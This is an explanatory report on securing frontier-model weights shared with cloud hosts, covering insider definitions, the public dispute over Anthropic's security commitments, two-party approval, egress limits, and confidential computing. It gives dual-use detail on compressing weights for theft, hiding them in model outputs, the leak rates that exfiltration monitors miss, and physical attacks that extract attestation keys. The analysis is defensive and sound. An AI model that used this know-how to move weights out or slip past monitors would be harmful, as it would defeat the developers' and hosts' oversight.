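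The open-weight objection is therefore strongest for older models. A developer could sensibly guard its newest models at SL4 and relax the protection once freely available models can do the same work. Anthropic already applies different standards to different models. Its February Risk Report shows that Claude Sonnet 4 remained under the weaker ASL-2 standard while more capable models had moved to ASL-3.

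This is difficult for Mythos, however, because the public uses the same weights under the name Fable. RAND noted that commercial models have to be online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An SL5 programme for Mythos would have to cover every machine that serves Fable, or Anthropic would have to go back to withholding the model from the public.

### Do the standards say how to check a partner or host?

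The standards say little about this, whether the partner only sends requests or holds the weights.

ASL-3 has a brief rule for partners that only send requests. Before Anthropic exempts a customer from some of its classifiers, it must already have a relationship with the customer and check that the customer is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. The published description does not define basic security or say who verifies it.

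The deployment half of ASL-3 is fairly specific about models on other companies' clouds. Anthropic applies the same classifiers and access rules everywhere. It also runs its later checks for misuse on every platform, with some technical differences. The security half requires Anthropic to document how a model will meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner uses different safeguards. But it does not set a test that the partner must pass or give an outside auditor the right to inspect the partner's machines.

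RAND's levels leave a similar gap because RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to apply to themselves. A developer at SL4 with a host at SL2 presumably has SL2 protection, but RAND gives no procedure for rating a developer and its hosts together. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks don't give one either, although OpenAI's covers supplier security and audits in general terms.

A workable rule could be simple. Before a host receives the weights, an independent tester could check it against the same security level as the developer, including its backups and the route the file takes to reach it, and repeat the test after major changes. A partner that only sends requests needs a much lighter check of its logins, its API keys and how it stores the model's answers. Holding a bank to SL4 because it uses Mythos through an API would be expensive and wouldn't protect the weights, since the bank doesn't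 have them.

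## Who counts as an insider when several companies are involved?

An insider is someone who can use their legitimate access to a system to harm it. At a company that does everything itself, insiders are mostly its own employees. Mythos also runs on other companies' machines, and outside contractors and evaluators work with it, so its insiders could have different employers. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover the best-placed insiders, so the threats it covers depend on whether an Amazon engineer or a Google executive counts as one of them.

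### Who has access, and who vets them

| Group | What they could take or misuse | Who vets them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The weights (for the few who can read them), the running model, research methods and plans | The developer |
| The developer's contractors | The running model, sometimes with safeguards off | Often the contractor's own employer |
| A cloud host's engineers and executives | The weights on the host's machines and customers' requests, as far as the host's controls allow | The host |
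| Outside evaluators | A model without safeguards, confidential documents, and sometimes the weights | Their employer, under conditions the developer sets |
| Staff of partners that only use the model | The model's answers and the partner's login | The partner |

The developer fully vets only its own staff. It usually checks a partner as an organization and lets the partner decide which employees to trust. Anthropic did the same with its data-labelling vendors, whose contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in April.

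An evaluator's access can be narrow. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages removed from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report. A reviewer could have leaked this confidential material, but it did not include a model. Evaluators who test unreleased models without cyber safeguards have riskier access, and Anthropic now sets requirements they must meet before they get it.

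Governments vet some users themselves. According to Anthropic's February report, everyone using Claude Gov, its models for national security work, needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work inside an approved network. Anthropic did not monitor what they did with the models, so it relied on the government to choose trustworthy people and watch them.

### What Anthropic excluded in May 2025

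Anthropic narrowed its security promise on 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The promise had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all insiders working for a state, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved.

A footnote in that version defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 still requires protection against basic insiders, who don't have lasting access and can't request temporary access.

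Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify defending against the excluded group. It was mainly worried that large numbers of people would get help with weapons from a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk.

The policy also lists outside attackers. ASL-3 is meant to stop "corporate espionage teams", but not the roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

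### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

- ASL-3 promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
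- Claude's weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft datacentres, judging by the regions where those companies offer it.
- A senior executive at one of them could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
- A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He cared more about whether the policy could be taken literally.

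Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that the scenario was absurd, because getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain and executives would go to prison. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Hodak's point is a reason to think a theft is less likely, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic promised, since the policy covers attackers by type, regardless of how likely they are to try.

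Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 everywhere, including cloud environments, with no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that nobody at a cloud company could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton then answered that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

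Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. He counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorized access, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that he had discussed the wording with between five and fifteen people, and that those outside Anthropic had all taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but thought Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

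Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to people with access to *systems that process* the weights, who could include anyone who can walk up to the machines or log in to them. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights themselves, and said he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

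Karnofsky now said that he counted cloud employees as attackers ASL-3 had to stop if they could reach the machines but had no permission to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic did stop them, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic stopped them. The two now mostly agreed about what the policy required for these employees but disagreed about whether Anthropic met it.

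Another commenter defended the cloud companies, noting that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in AWS's claim that its own staff are locked out of customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Who is right depends on how well the hardware can keep its owner out.

### What each side established

Habryka had the better reading of the footnote. Karnofsky's broad use of "insider" is normal in the security profession, and CISA's definition includes contractors and vendors. But Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the exclusion by saying that few employees could steal a model. Neither the wording nor the justification fits the staff of three other very large companies.

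Anthropic had a stronger defence in the policy's exclusion of about ten groups with state-level resources. Google and Microsoft could plausibly be among the ten, since both employ researchers who find unknown software flaws. Habryka rejected this defence because a theft from a company's own datacentre would not require such flaws, and because he thought more than ten organizations would then qualify. His second reason is reasonable, but the first is weaker because the policy excludes these groups for their capabilities, whatever method they use.

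The exchange did not settle whether Anthropic had violated its promise. Habryka did not show how anyone could get the weights out of a particular datacentre. He was also probably wrong to infer that Microsoft had them just because it offered Claude, since Anthropic was still running the models that Microsoft sold as late as April 2026. Anthropic offered assurances but no evidence. The exchange did show that the promise was unclear enough for one of its defenders at Anthropic to misread it.

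Another commenter raised a more practical problem with excluding insiders. ASL-3 is supposed to stop criminal groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic could not stop a dishonest engineer from copying the weights, it might not stop a criminal using an honest engineer's login either. Controls like hardware keys make the login harder to steal, but someone who takes over the engineer's computer while the engineer is working may not need to steal the login.

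### How later policies changed the question

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. But Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report kept the old definition of a sophisticated insider and did not say whether it covers a host's staff.

Anthropic did change its reason for not protecting against sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it argued that the danger did not warrant this protection. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The newer reason is more worrying because it means Anthropic could not provide this protection even if the danger grew.

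Anthropic's rewritten policy of the same month also made the dispute harder to repeat, because a critic can no longer simply compare the company's defences with a list of attackers it has promised to stop. Anthropic stopped defining future protection by lists of controls and now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic presumably decides for itself whether its argument is strong.

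For models that can automate top-level research, Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends controls on a developer's "employees and contractors" up to the chief executive, but does not mention a cloud company's executives. It separately calls for a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states, could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That argument would have to cover theft by a cloud host, whether or not its staff count as insiders. Neither recommendation binds Anthropic unconditionally.

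### Insider cases at AI companies

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Justice Department, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded.

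The indictment describes how he avoided notice. He copied material into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the door of a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after detecting a later set of uploads. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about a year and a half before. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

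In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. A company's accusation in a civil suit is much weaker evidence than a jury's verdict.

Ding took trade secrets that could help someone build a better datacentre for AI, but his files did not contain weights, so nobody could use them to run one of Google's models. The closest public example of an insider taking weights is the Mistral leak of January 2024, and the person responsible worked for a customer. A policy that counted only the developer's employees as insiders would not have covered that person.

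### Why knowledge is harder to confine than a file

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and monitor every connection to them, but it can't control its researchers' knowledge in the same way. RAND consulted 20 experts for its 2026 report on this knowledge, which it calls algorithmic insights.

These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. RAND cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a drop of nearly two-thirds each year.

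The same insight may exist in code, in a design document, on a slide and in several people's heads. A company that locks down the code still has to protect the other copies. Many insights are also far too small for limits on outgoing data to catch. A two-terabyte weight file is more than 600 million times larger than a page of plain text, which takes up about three kilobytes.

An important insight can still be short and hard to guard. The experts' example was the attention mechanism, the idea behind the transformer design used in today's language models. Someone could have given away its essentials in a chat at a party. The experts considered human spying, which in their view included accidental disclosures by employees, the most serious threat. They also thought that even an amateur, such as a former employee who remembers how things work, could plausibly exploit some weaknesses.

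One newer risk is that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may include a restricted technique in its answer to an employee who has no permission to see it.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately, while one who steals an insight may be able to improve every model they build afterwards, but only if they have the processors, data and engineers to use it. A criminal group would therefore usually gain more from the weights, while a rival AI company might prefer the insight. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a cloud engineer who copied the weights could learn something about Anthropic's methods as well.

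RAND's main defence for insights is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. At its stricter security levels, RAND also calls for government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. It expects protecting insights to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers have to talk to each other. It suggests a company could reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

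### Limiting what one insider can do

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to remove permanent high-level access and give researchers tools that work without it. Anyone who still needed access would get the minimum permissions for a limited time. The company has since applied the same idea to documents. Since July 2026 its policy has required it to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had to see them.

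A cloud company's own engineers still have to maintain the machines, so if Anthropic halves the number of its own staff who can reach the weights, the number at Amazon stays the same.

Vetting can reveal a false identity, a criminal record or a conflict of interest. It is less useful against an honest employee who later gets into debt or whose family is threatened by a foreign government. It also varies between companies, and a developer may have no right to see how a host checked a particular engineer. Anthropic's policy requires a senior official to review major deployment contracts, which gives the company a chance to demand common rules.

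Separation of duties divides a sensitive job between people. For example, the engineer who writes the software that loads the weights should not also be able to approve it, install it and delete the records of what it did. Anthropic's 2024 plan included mandatory review of production code and a security team's review of infrastructure changes. Separating duties is effective against one dishonest engineer, but small teams often struggle to keep the jobs separate when something breaks at night.

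Companies can also make exporting data difficult by issuing devices, such as laptops, that block memory sticks and personal cloud accounts and run only approved programs. Ding's case shows a weakness in allowing only approved programs, because an ordinary note-taking app would probably be approved. Users can photograph the screen of even a perfectly locked laptop. Photographs are a serious threat to design documents but practically useless for copying terabytes of weights.

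### Two-party authorization

In a typical two-party authorization system, an engineer who needs to read the weights submits a request with a reason, and a second person approves or refuses it. The system issues a short-lived login only after approval, and it records both names. Anthropic's 2024 plan also required the engineer to confirm the request with a physical security key.

Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of being willing to help steal the weights, independently of the others. The chance that both a particular engineer and a particular approver are willing is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But if a willing engineer can choose among 20 approvers, the chance that at least one of them is also willing is about 18%. The system should therefore assign the approver, or the list of approvers should at least be short.

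The rule also fails if the approver is honest but careless. Someone who receives 50 routine requests a day may stop reading them, and a requester can easily invent a good reason. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favour. Approvers need few enough requests to examine each one, and enough technical knowledge to recognize when a request is unusual.

### When one company controls both approvers

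The calculation assumes that the two people decide independently, which they may not do if they have the same boss. In Habryka's scenario, a cloud company executive who wants the weights tells one engineer to make the request and another to approve it. Both comply, so the system records that two people agreed, even though the executive made the decision for both of them.

If the company also runs the approval system, the executive may not need the second engineer, because an administrator could add a new approver, open a second account for the first engineer, or turn off the approval check.

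The solution is to have one approver at the host and one at the developer. For the numbers below, we assume a 1% yearly chance that the host's leadership orders a theft and a 1% chance that any given approver is corrupt. We also assume that the host's employees always obey such an order. We invented these figures to show the size of the effect.

| Who approves | What a theft requires | Chance per year |
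|---|---|---|
| Two people at the host | An order from the host's leadership, or two corrupt approvers | About 1% |
| One at the host and one at the developer | An order or a corrupt approver at the host, and a corrupt approver at the developer | About 0.02% |

Moving one approver to another company makes the theft about 50 times less likely in this example. Real employees sometimes refuse illegal orders or report them, so the true benefit would be smaller. Even if only half the orders succeeded, the shared boss would still be by far the biggest weakness in the first arrangement.

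Anthropic has published little about who approves access to its model weights. It wrote in its February report that "a second employee" must approve access, which suggests that both people work for the same company. This may be different at companies that host its models. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS keeps developers out of the account where it runs their models, so any two-party check there probably involves two AWS employees unless the companies have agreed otherwise.

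It must also be technically impossible to access the weights without the developer's approval. Requiring an email to Anthropic for permission would not stop an executive who is willing to steal. A stronger method is to encrypt the weights and leave the key with the developer, whose approver releases it only for an agreed purpose. The host then cannot read the stored file without the developer. But once the model is running, the weights are in the memory of the host's machines, where only hardware that blocks the host's access can protect them.

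This gives the developer a veto over part of the host's business. If machines fail overnight and nobody at Anthropic answers, the cloud company may be unable to restart the service for its customers. The companies would probably want an emergency procedure that lets the host act alone, but a dishonest executive could use it too. The procedure should at least alert the developer immediately and release the key only to machines the developer has already approved.

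## Can network limits and sealed hardware keep the weights in place?

Requiring two people to approve access doesn't help once an attacker controls a machine that already has the weights in memory. The developer or host can still limit how fast data leaves the network, so that copying the weights out takes long enough for someone to notice. They can also run the model on hardware that hides the weights from whoever controls the machine.

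### How an egress limit slows a theft

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. It works because a weight file is much larger than the text a model produces. A 1,000-gigabyte file holds as much data as a day's answers for 33 million people, at ten pages each. A cap high enough that partners would never notice it can therefore still seriously hinder a thief.

The number of days a theft takes is

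T = W / (k × n × r)

where W is the size of the file, k is how many times smaller the thief can make it, n is the number of host machines the thief taps at once, and r is how much data each host can send out per day without anyone noticing.

The examples below use W = 1,000 GB and r = 10 GB a day. All the numbers are illustrative. The last two columns give the chance that the thief finishes undetected, assuming the defenders have the same chance of noticing the theft each day.

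| Theft | Days needed | Undetected, if the daily chance of noticing is 1% | Undetected, if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host, no compression | 100 | 37% | Under 1% |
| One host, file made 10 times smaller | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| Three hosts, file made 10 times smaller | 3.3 | 97% | 84% |

A slow theft gives defenders many chances to notice it, but only if they look. With a 1% daily chance of detection, even the 100-day theft succeeds more than a third of the time. The last row is somewhat too favourable to the thief, because tapping three hosts would probably make detection more likely.

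A network limit on each machine is weaker than one on the whole datacentre, because a thief can use more machines. Similarly, if two cloud companies hold identical weights, a thief with access to both could take half the file from each, and neither company would see more than half the traffic.

In May 2025 Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other new protections. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intruders. Anthropic also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

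Some large transfers are legitimate, because each new version of Mythos has to reach the cloud companies that run it. A thief could try to disguise a copy as one of these deliveries. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing such transfers only at agreed times, to agreed destinations, and with two people's approval. Egress limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive.

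Serving a model needs much less outside bandwidth than training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed connecting a group of, for example, 128 AI chips to each other at high speed but giving the group only a very slow outside connection. The chips could still answer text requests but could not usefully join a larger training run elsewhere. The design was meant to enforce treaties, but it would also slow the theft of weights. Scher and Thiergart thought it would need only minor changes to existing technology. A tight limit is therefore fairly practical for machines that only serve Mythos or Fable, and harder for research machines that regularly exchange large files.

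### How much smaller can a thief make the weights?

Companies that store weights at lower precision to save money can compress them only so far, because the model still has to run quickly. A thief can compress them further, since he can accept a file that takes a lot of work to unpack and repair.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes. They assumed an attacker who had broken into a server and could read the weights but had to send them out over the network. They compressed two small open models that stored each weight in 16 bits, retrained them briefly after unpacking, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

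| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The compressed model kept nearly all of the original's score at a fourteenth of the size. When a leading conventional method compressed the original by the same amount, the result scored no better than chance. The retraining used about one seven-thousandth as much text as the original training. The same retraining applied to random weights produced a model that scored no better than chance, so the compressed file must have preserved the knowledge.

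The result for the larger model is much less alarming. That model lost 22 points when compressed elevenfold, and at 3.01 bits the conventional method did just as well. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, so more retraining might have recovered some of the loss.

They also suggest that a thief might shrink Llama-3-70B, a model ten times larger, by a factor of 160. But they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. The experiments support a value of k around 10 better than one around 100. Even 10 may be too high for a difficult model, because a compressed model that does only slightly worse on a multiple-choice exam could lose more on long tasks such as building an exploit.

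How much a thief can shrink the file also depends on how many bits per weight it starts with. Hosts often serve models already compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight. Compressing an 8-bit file to 1.15 bits per weight makes it only about seven times smaller.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly the size they assumed for GPT-4. In their scenario, the thief controls 200,000 fake accounts at a service with 100 million daily users and uses a tenth of each answer sent to those accounts to hide pieces of the weights file. These assumptions give the following times.

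| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Made 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The right-hand column assumes more compression than the tests showed was possible without a clear loss of quality. The differences between the rows are more reliable, and they suggest an inexpensive defence. A developer can generate speech, images and video on separate machines, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text. The text estimate is probably low for Mythos, since AI agents that write and test code can produce far more than ten pages a day.

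A thief couldn't easily open 200,000 fake accounts for Mythos, but could use accounts for Fable, which has the same weights.

### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by changing the weights. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed file only 3 to 10% larger. They also tried rearranging the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could undo much of this rearrangement. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered working weights after a few dozen steps of retraining, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

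The paper's most useful defence was a forensic watermark that records where and when a copy was made. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and the watermark survived ordinary retraining. The paper does not test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

A watermark does not prevent theft, but it would be particularly helpful when several companies hold a model's weights. If Anthropic gave Amazon and Google differently marked copies, it could tell from a leaked file which company had lost it. Meta sent out identical copies in 2023, so a mark could not have identified the source of a leak. However, the developer needs the stolen file to read the mark, and a spy would not publish it.

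### Checking that answers really come from the model

An egress limit can't be lower than the service's normal traffic, which for a popular model can exceed the size of the weights. If 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about 3,000 GB daily. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in some of that text. Hiding data in ordinary-looking text is called steganography, and a filter that looks for strange text would probably miss it.

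Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a check for this. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number called a seed decides which one it picks. If the operator records the seed, a second machine running the same model should make the same choices. The check has three steps:

1. The service records each request, its answer and the seed.
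2. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of them.
3. The server compares the tokens, and staff investigate answers that differ too much.

The trusted server can check a whole answer in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it. If it checks only a sample of answers, that sample must be secret and random, or a thief can hide data only in the answers that won't be checked.

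Even honest servers don't produce identical outputs, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. A careful thief can hide data in those choices. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hiding data. At that rate, a thief who could otherwise take a 1,000 GB model in about a day, by using all of a busy service's traffic, would need more than 200 days.

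Compression would cancel much of that gain. A thief who first made the file 14 times smaller would need about 14 days instead of 200. But the calculation assumes the thief can use every answer the service sends and the full theoretical capacity of each, which a real attacker probably couldn't do.

Their work left open how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token marked dangerous. The rule set off alarms on nearly all the honest traffic and completely missed a thief who did not know the seeds.

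They replaced it with a running score. The score starts at 1, rises when suspicious differences appear more often than they do in honest traffic, and falls when they don't. An alarm sounds at 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the honest traffic used to set it up resembles the real traffic.

In tests on four models, the new monitor caught the thief without the seeds every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A thief who knew the seeds was harder to catch. At the fastest leak rate tested on each model, the monitor caught this thief every time on two models, in fewer than 2% of trials on a third, and never on the fourth. The tests stopped after 250 answers, but a real theft would need far more, so the monitor might have caught some of the thefts it missed if the tests had run longer.

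The leaks it missed were slow, at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, with 1,000 GB of text leaving each day, a 1,000 GB file would take about three years to leak, or about 11 weeks if the thief first made it 14 times smaller. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, and a thief who had already copied the encrypted weight file from storage might need only that key. Because a server could be compromised, it should not keep a key to the stored file after loading the weights.

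Whoever runs the check needs the requests, the answers, the seeds and a trusted copy of the model. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS doesn't share customers' requests and answers with Anthropic, so AWS would have to run the check itself or let a sealed machine do it. A check by AWS could catch an outsider who had broken into its servers, but AWS's leadership could switch it off. The method also assumes that nobody steals the machines and that data can leave only through the API.

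### How confidential computing works

With NVIDIA's AI processors, which work together with a protected main processor from Intel or AMD, confidential computing hides the weights from the host roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The host stores only the encrypted file.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed section of a server. The main processor encrypts this section's memory with a key the host never sees.
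3. As the software starts, the hardware measures it by calculating a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The AI processor measures its own internal software in the same way.
4. Both processors sign reports of their measurements, using keys that trace back to secrets in the chips. This is remote attestation, proof to someone elsewhere of what code is running.
5. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only the sealed section can read.
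6. The sealed section decrypts the weights and passes them over an encrypted link to the AI processor, which starts answering requests.

The fifth step gives the developer control, because a host that changes the software won't receive the key. The developer can also refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of such machines, combines the reports from the main processor and the AI processor into one report, which the key server checks.

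*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined how this works on an NVIDIA H100. The weights have to be readable inside the AI processor, because it can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so a firewall blocks the host from the processor's memory. A scan of the chip's control settings returned data from about 8% of them with protection off and from 0.02% with it on. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all the settings that are still readable do, because the company has published few details of the design.

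They found some leaks, which they reported to NVIDIA. The host could still see which kinds of command the main processor was sending and could estimate the size of some transfers. It could also reorder or repeat some commands. None of this revealed the weights. The host can also switch the machine off at any time, since the technology does not guarantee that a service will keep running.

Attestation proves which software is running but not that it is safe. A flaw in the approved program could let an attacker send a request that runs their own code inside the sealed section, where the weights are. The developer therefore needs to keep that program small and check every update before adding it to the approved list.

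### What someone with the server in their hands can do

Several recent attacks have got past the main processor's protection, mostly by tampering with the server's memory. In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech announced *TEE.fail*, which uses a device placed between the main processor and its memory. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers used the device to watch the encrypted traffic to memory and extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's protected machines, even fully updated ones.

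Some of these were attestation keys, which the processor uses to sign its reports. SecurityWeek explained that an attacker with such a key can also defeat NVIDIA's protection by running AI work unprotected while making it appear protected. In the process above, the developer's key server would receive a valid report and send the key for the weights to a machine the attacker could read. A list of approved machines might not prevent this if the attacker had taken the attestation key from a machine on the list.

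SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, mentions several other attacks. Two interfere with how the processor tracks where its data is in memory, and another exploits signals that the host's software sends to the sealed section. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like the last one with an update, but it is much harder to stop someone from attaching a device to a server.

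TEE.fail requires physical access, so a criminal who breaks in over the internet can't use it. A cloud company's technicians could, and so could a spy who got a job as one. This supports Habryka's side of the dispute over whether a cloud executive could order a theft. Confidential computing doesn't make such a theft impossible, but it does make it slower and riskier, because someone has to open a server in a monitored building without being noticed.

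A host can make physical attacks harder by locking server cabinets, filming repairs and never letting technicians work on these machines alone. The developer could ask for the right to inspect the machines, and could withhold the key after any unexplained shutdown.

### Models that need many processors

The largest models need several AI processors at once, and data moving between them needs protection too. Gu and colleagues could test only one processor at a time because their system did not yet support more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on newer hardware that ran models across eight processors in one server, connected by encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is practical.

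Protection slowed responses to requests by about 1 to 3% when the software was well configured. Ordinary software slowed by 30 to 40% in some cases, mainly because it had not been adapted to the encrypted links. Training slowed by about 10 to 13%, and by more in one configuration. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason not to protect machines that only answer requests, though a company would have to do some engineering first. The tests measured speed and did not check whether the protection worked.

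Protection is less mature when a model runs across several servers. AI processors in different servers can normally send data directly to each other, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so the data takes a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay. They expect a new hardware standard to allow direct transfers eventually. Until then, a host may have to choose between speed and protection for a model too large for one server. Amazon and Google also run models on AI chips they designed, and the results for NVIDIA's chips may not apply to those.

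### A device built only to hold weights

A stronger idea is to build hardware that can't release the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call this a secure weight module. They drew on the views of more than 20 experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among the field's priorities. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective.

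Current confidential computing adds protection to general-purpose machines, where a flaw in the operating system, a driver or any of many other parts may expose the weights. The module would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one sealed device. It would have only a fixed set of operations for answering requests, with no operating system and no general instructions that someone could use to copy data. If its sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its contents. This design is close to the special hardware that RAND lists for SL5.

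Such a device would also be easier to verify. An ordinary AI processor is too complicated for anyone to prove mathematically that it never leaks, but a simpler chip that does one job might allow such a proof.

The full module is probably several years away. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop casings that could resist a state's attacks. They also want the module to be less than 10% slower than ordinary hardware. Developers would have to find a safe way to load new models, which matters because Anthropic has released three versions of Mythos since June. The module would be of little use for research that changes the weights.

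Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation from the model's answers, which Gekker and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem.

### Which measures still rely on the host?

| Measure | Whom the developer has to trust | What a dishonest host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit run by the host | The host's network staff and managers | Raise the limit, or carry out a drive |
| Output checks run by the host | The host's staff and managers | Skip the checks |
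| Output checks run by the developer | The host's records of requests and answers | Falsify the records, or use another way out |
| Watermark added by the developer | Nobody at the host | Keep the stolen copy secret, or try to remove the mark |
| Confidential computing, with the developer holding the key | The chipmakers, the approved software and the people guarding the servers | Attack a server physically |
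| Secure weight module | The module's designers and manufacturers | Switch it off, or train an imitation on its answers |

An egress limit run by the host helps against ordinary employees who can't change the network settings and against outsiders who break in, but it offers little protection from the host's own leadership. Confidential computing is the only measure available now that stops the host's administrators from simply reading the weights, so a developer has good reason to insist on holding the key itself.

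The two measures work best together because the egress limit still slows the theft if an attacker finds a flaw in the approved software and reaches the weights over the internet. Neither measure stops an executive at the host who can send a technician to open the server and carry the weights out on a drive.

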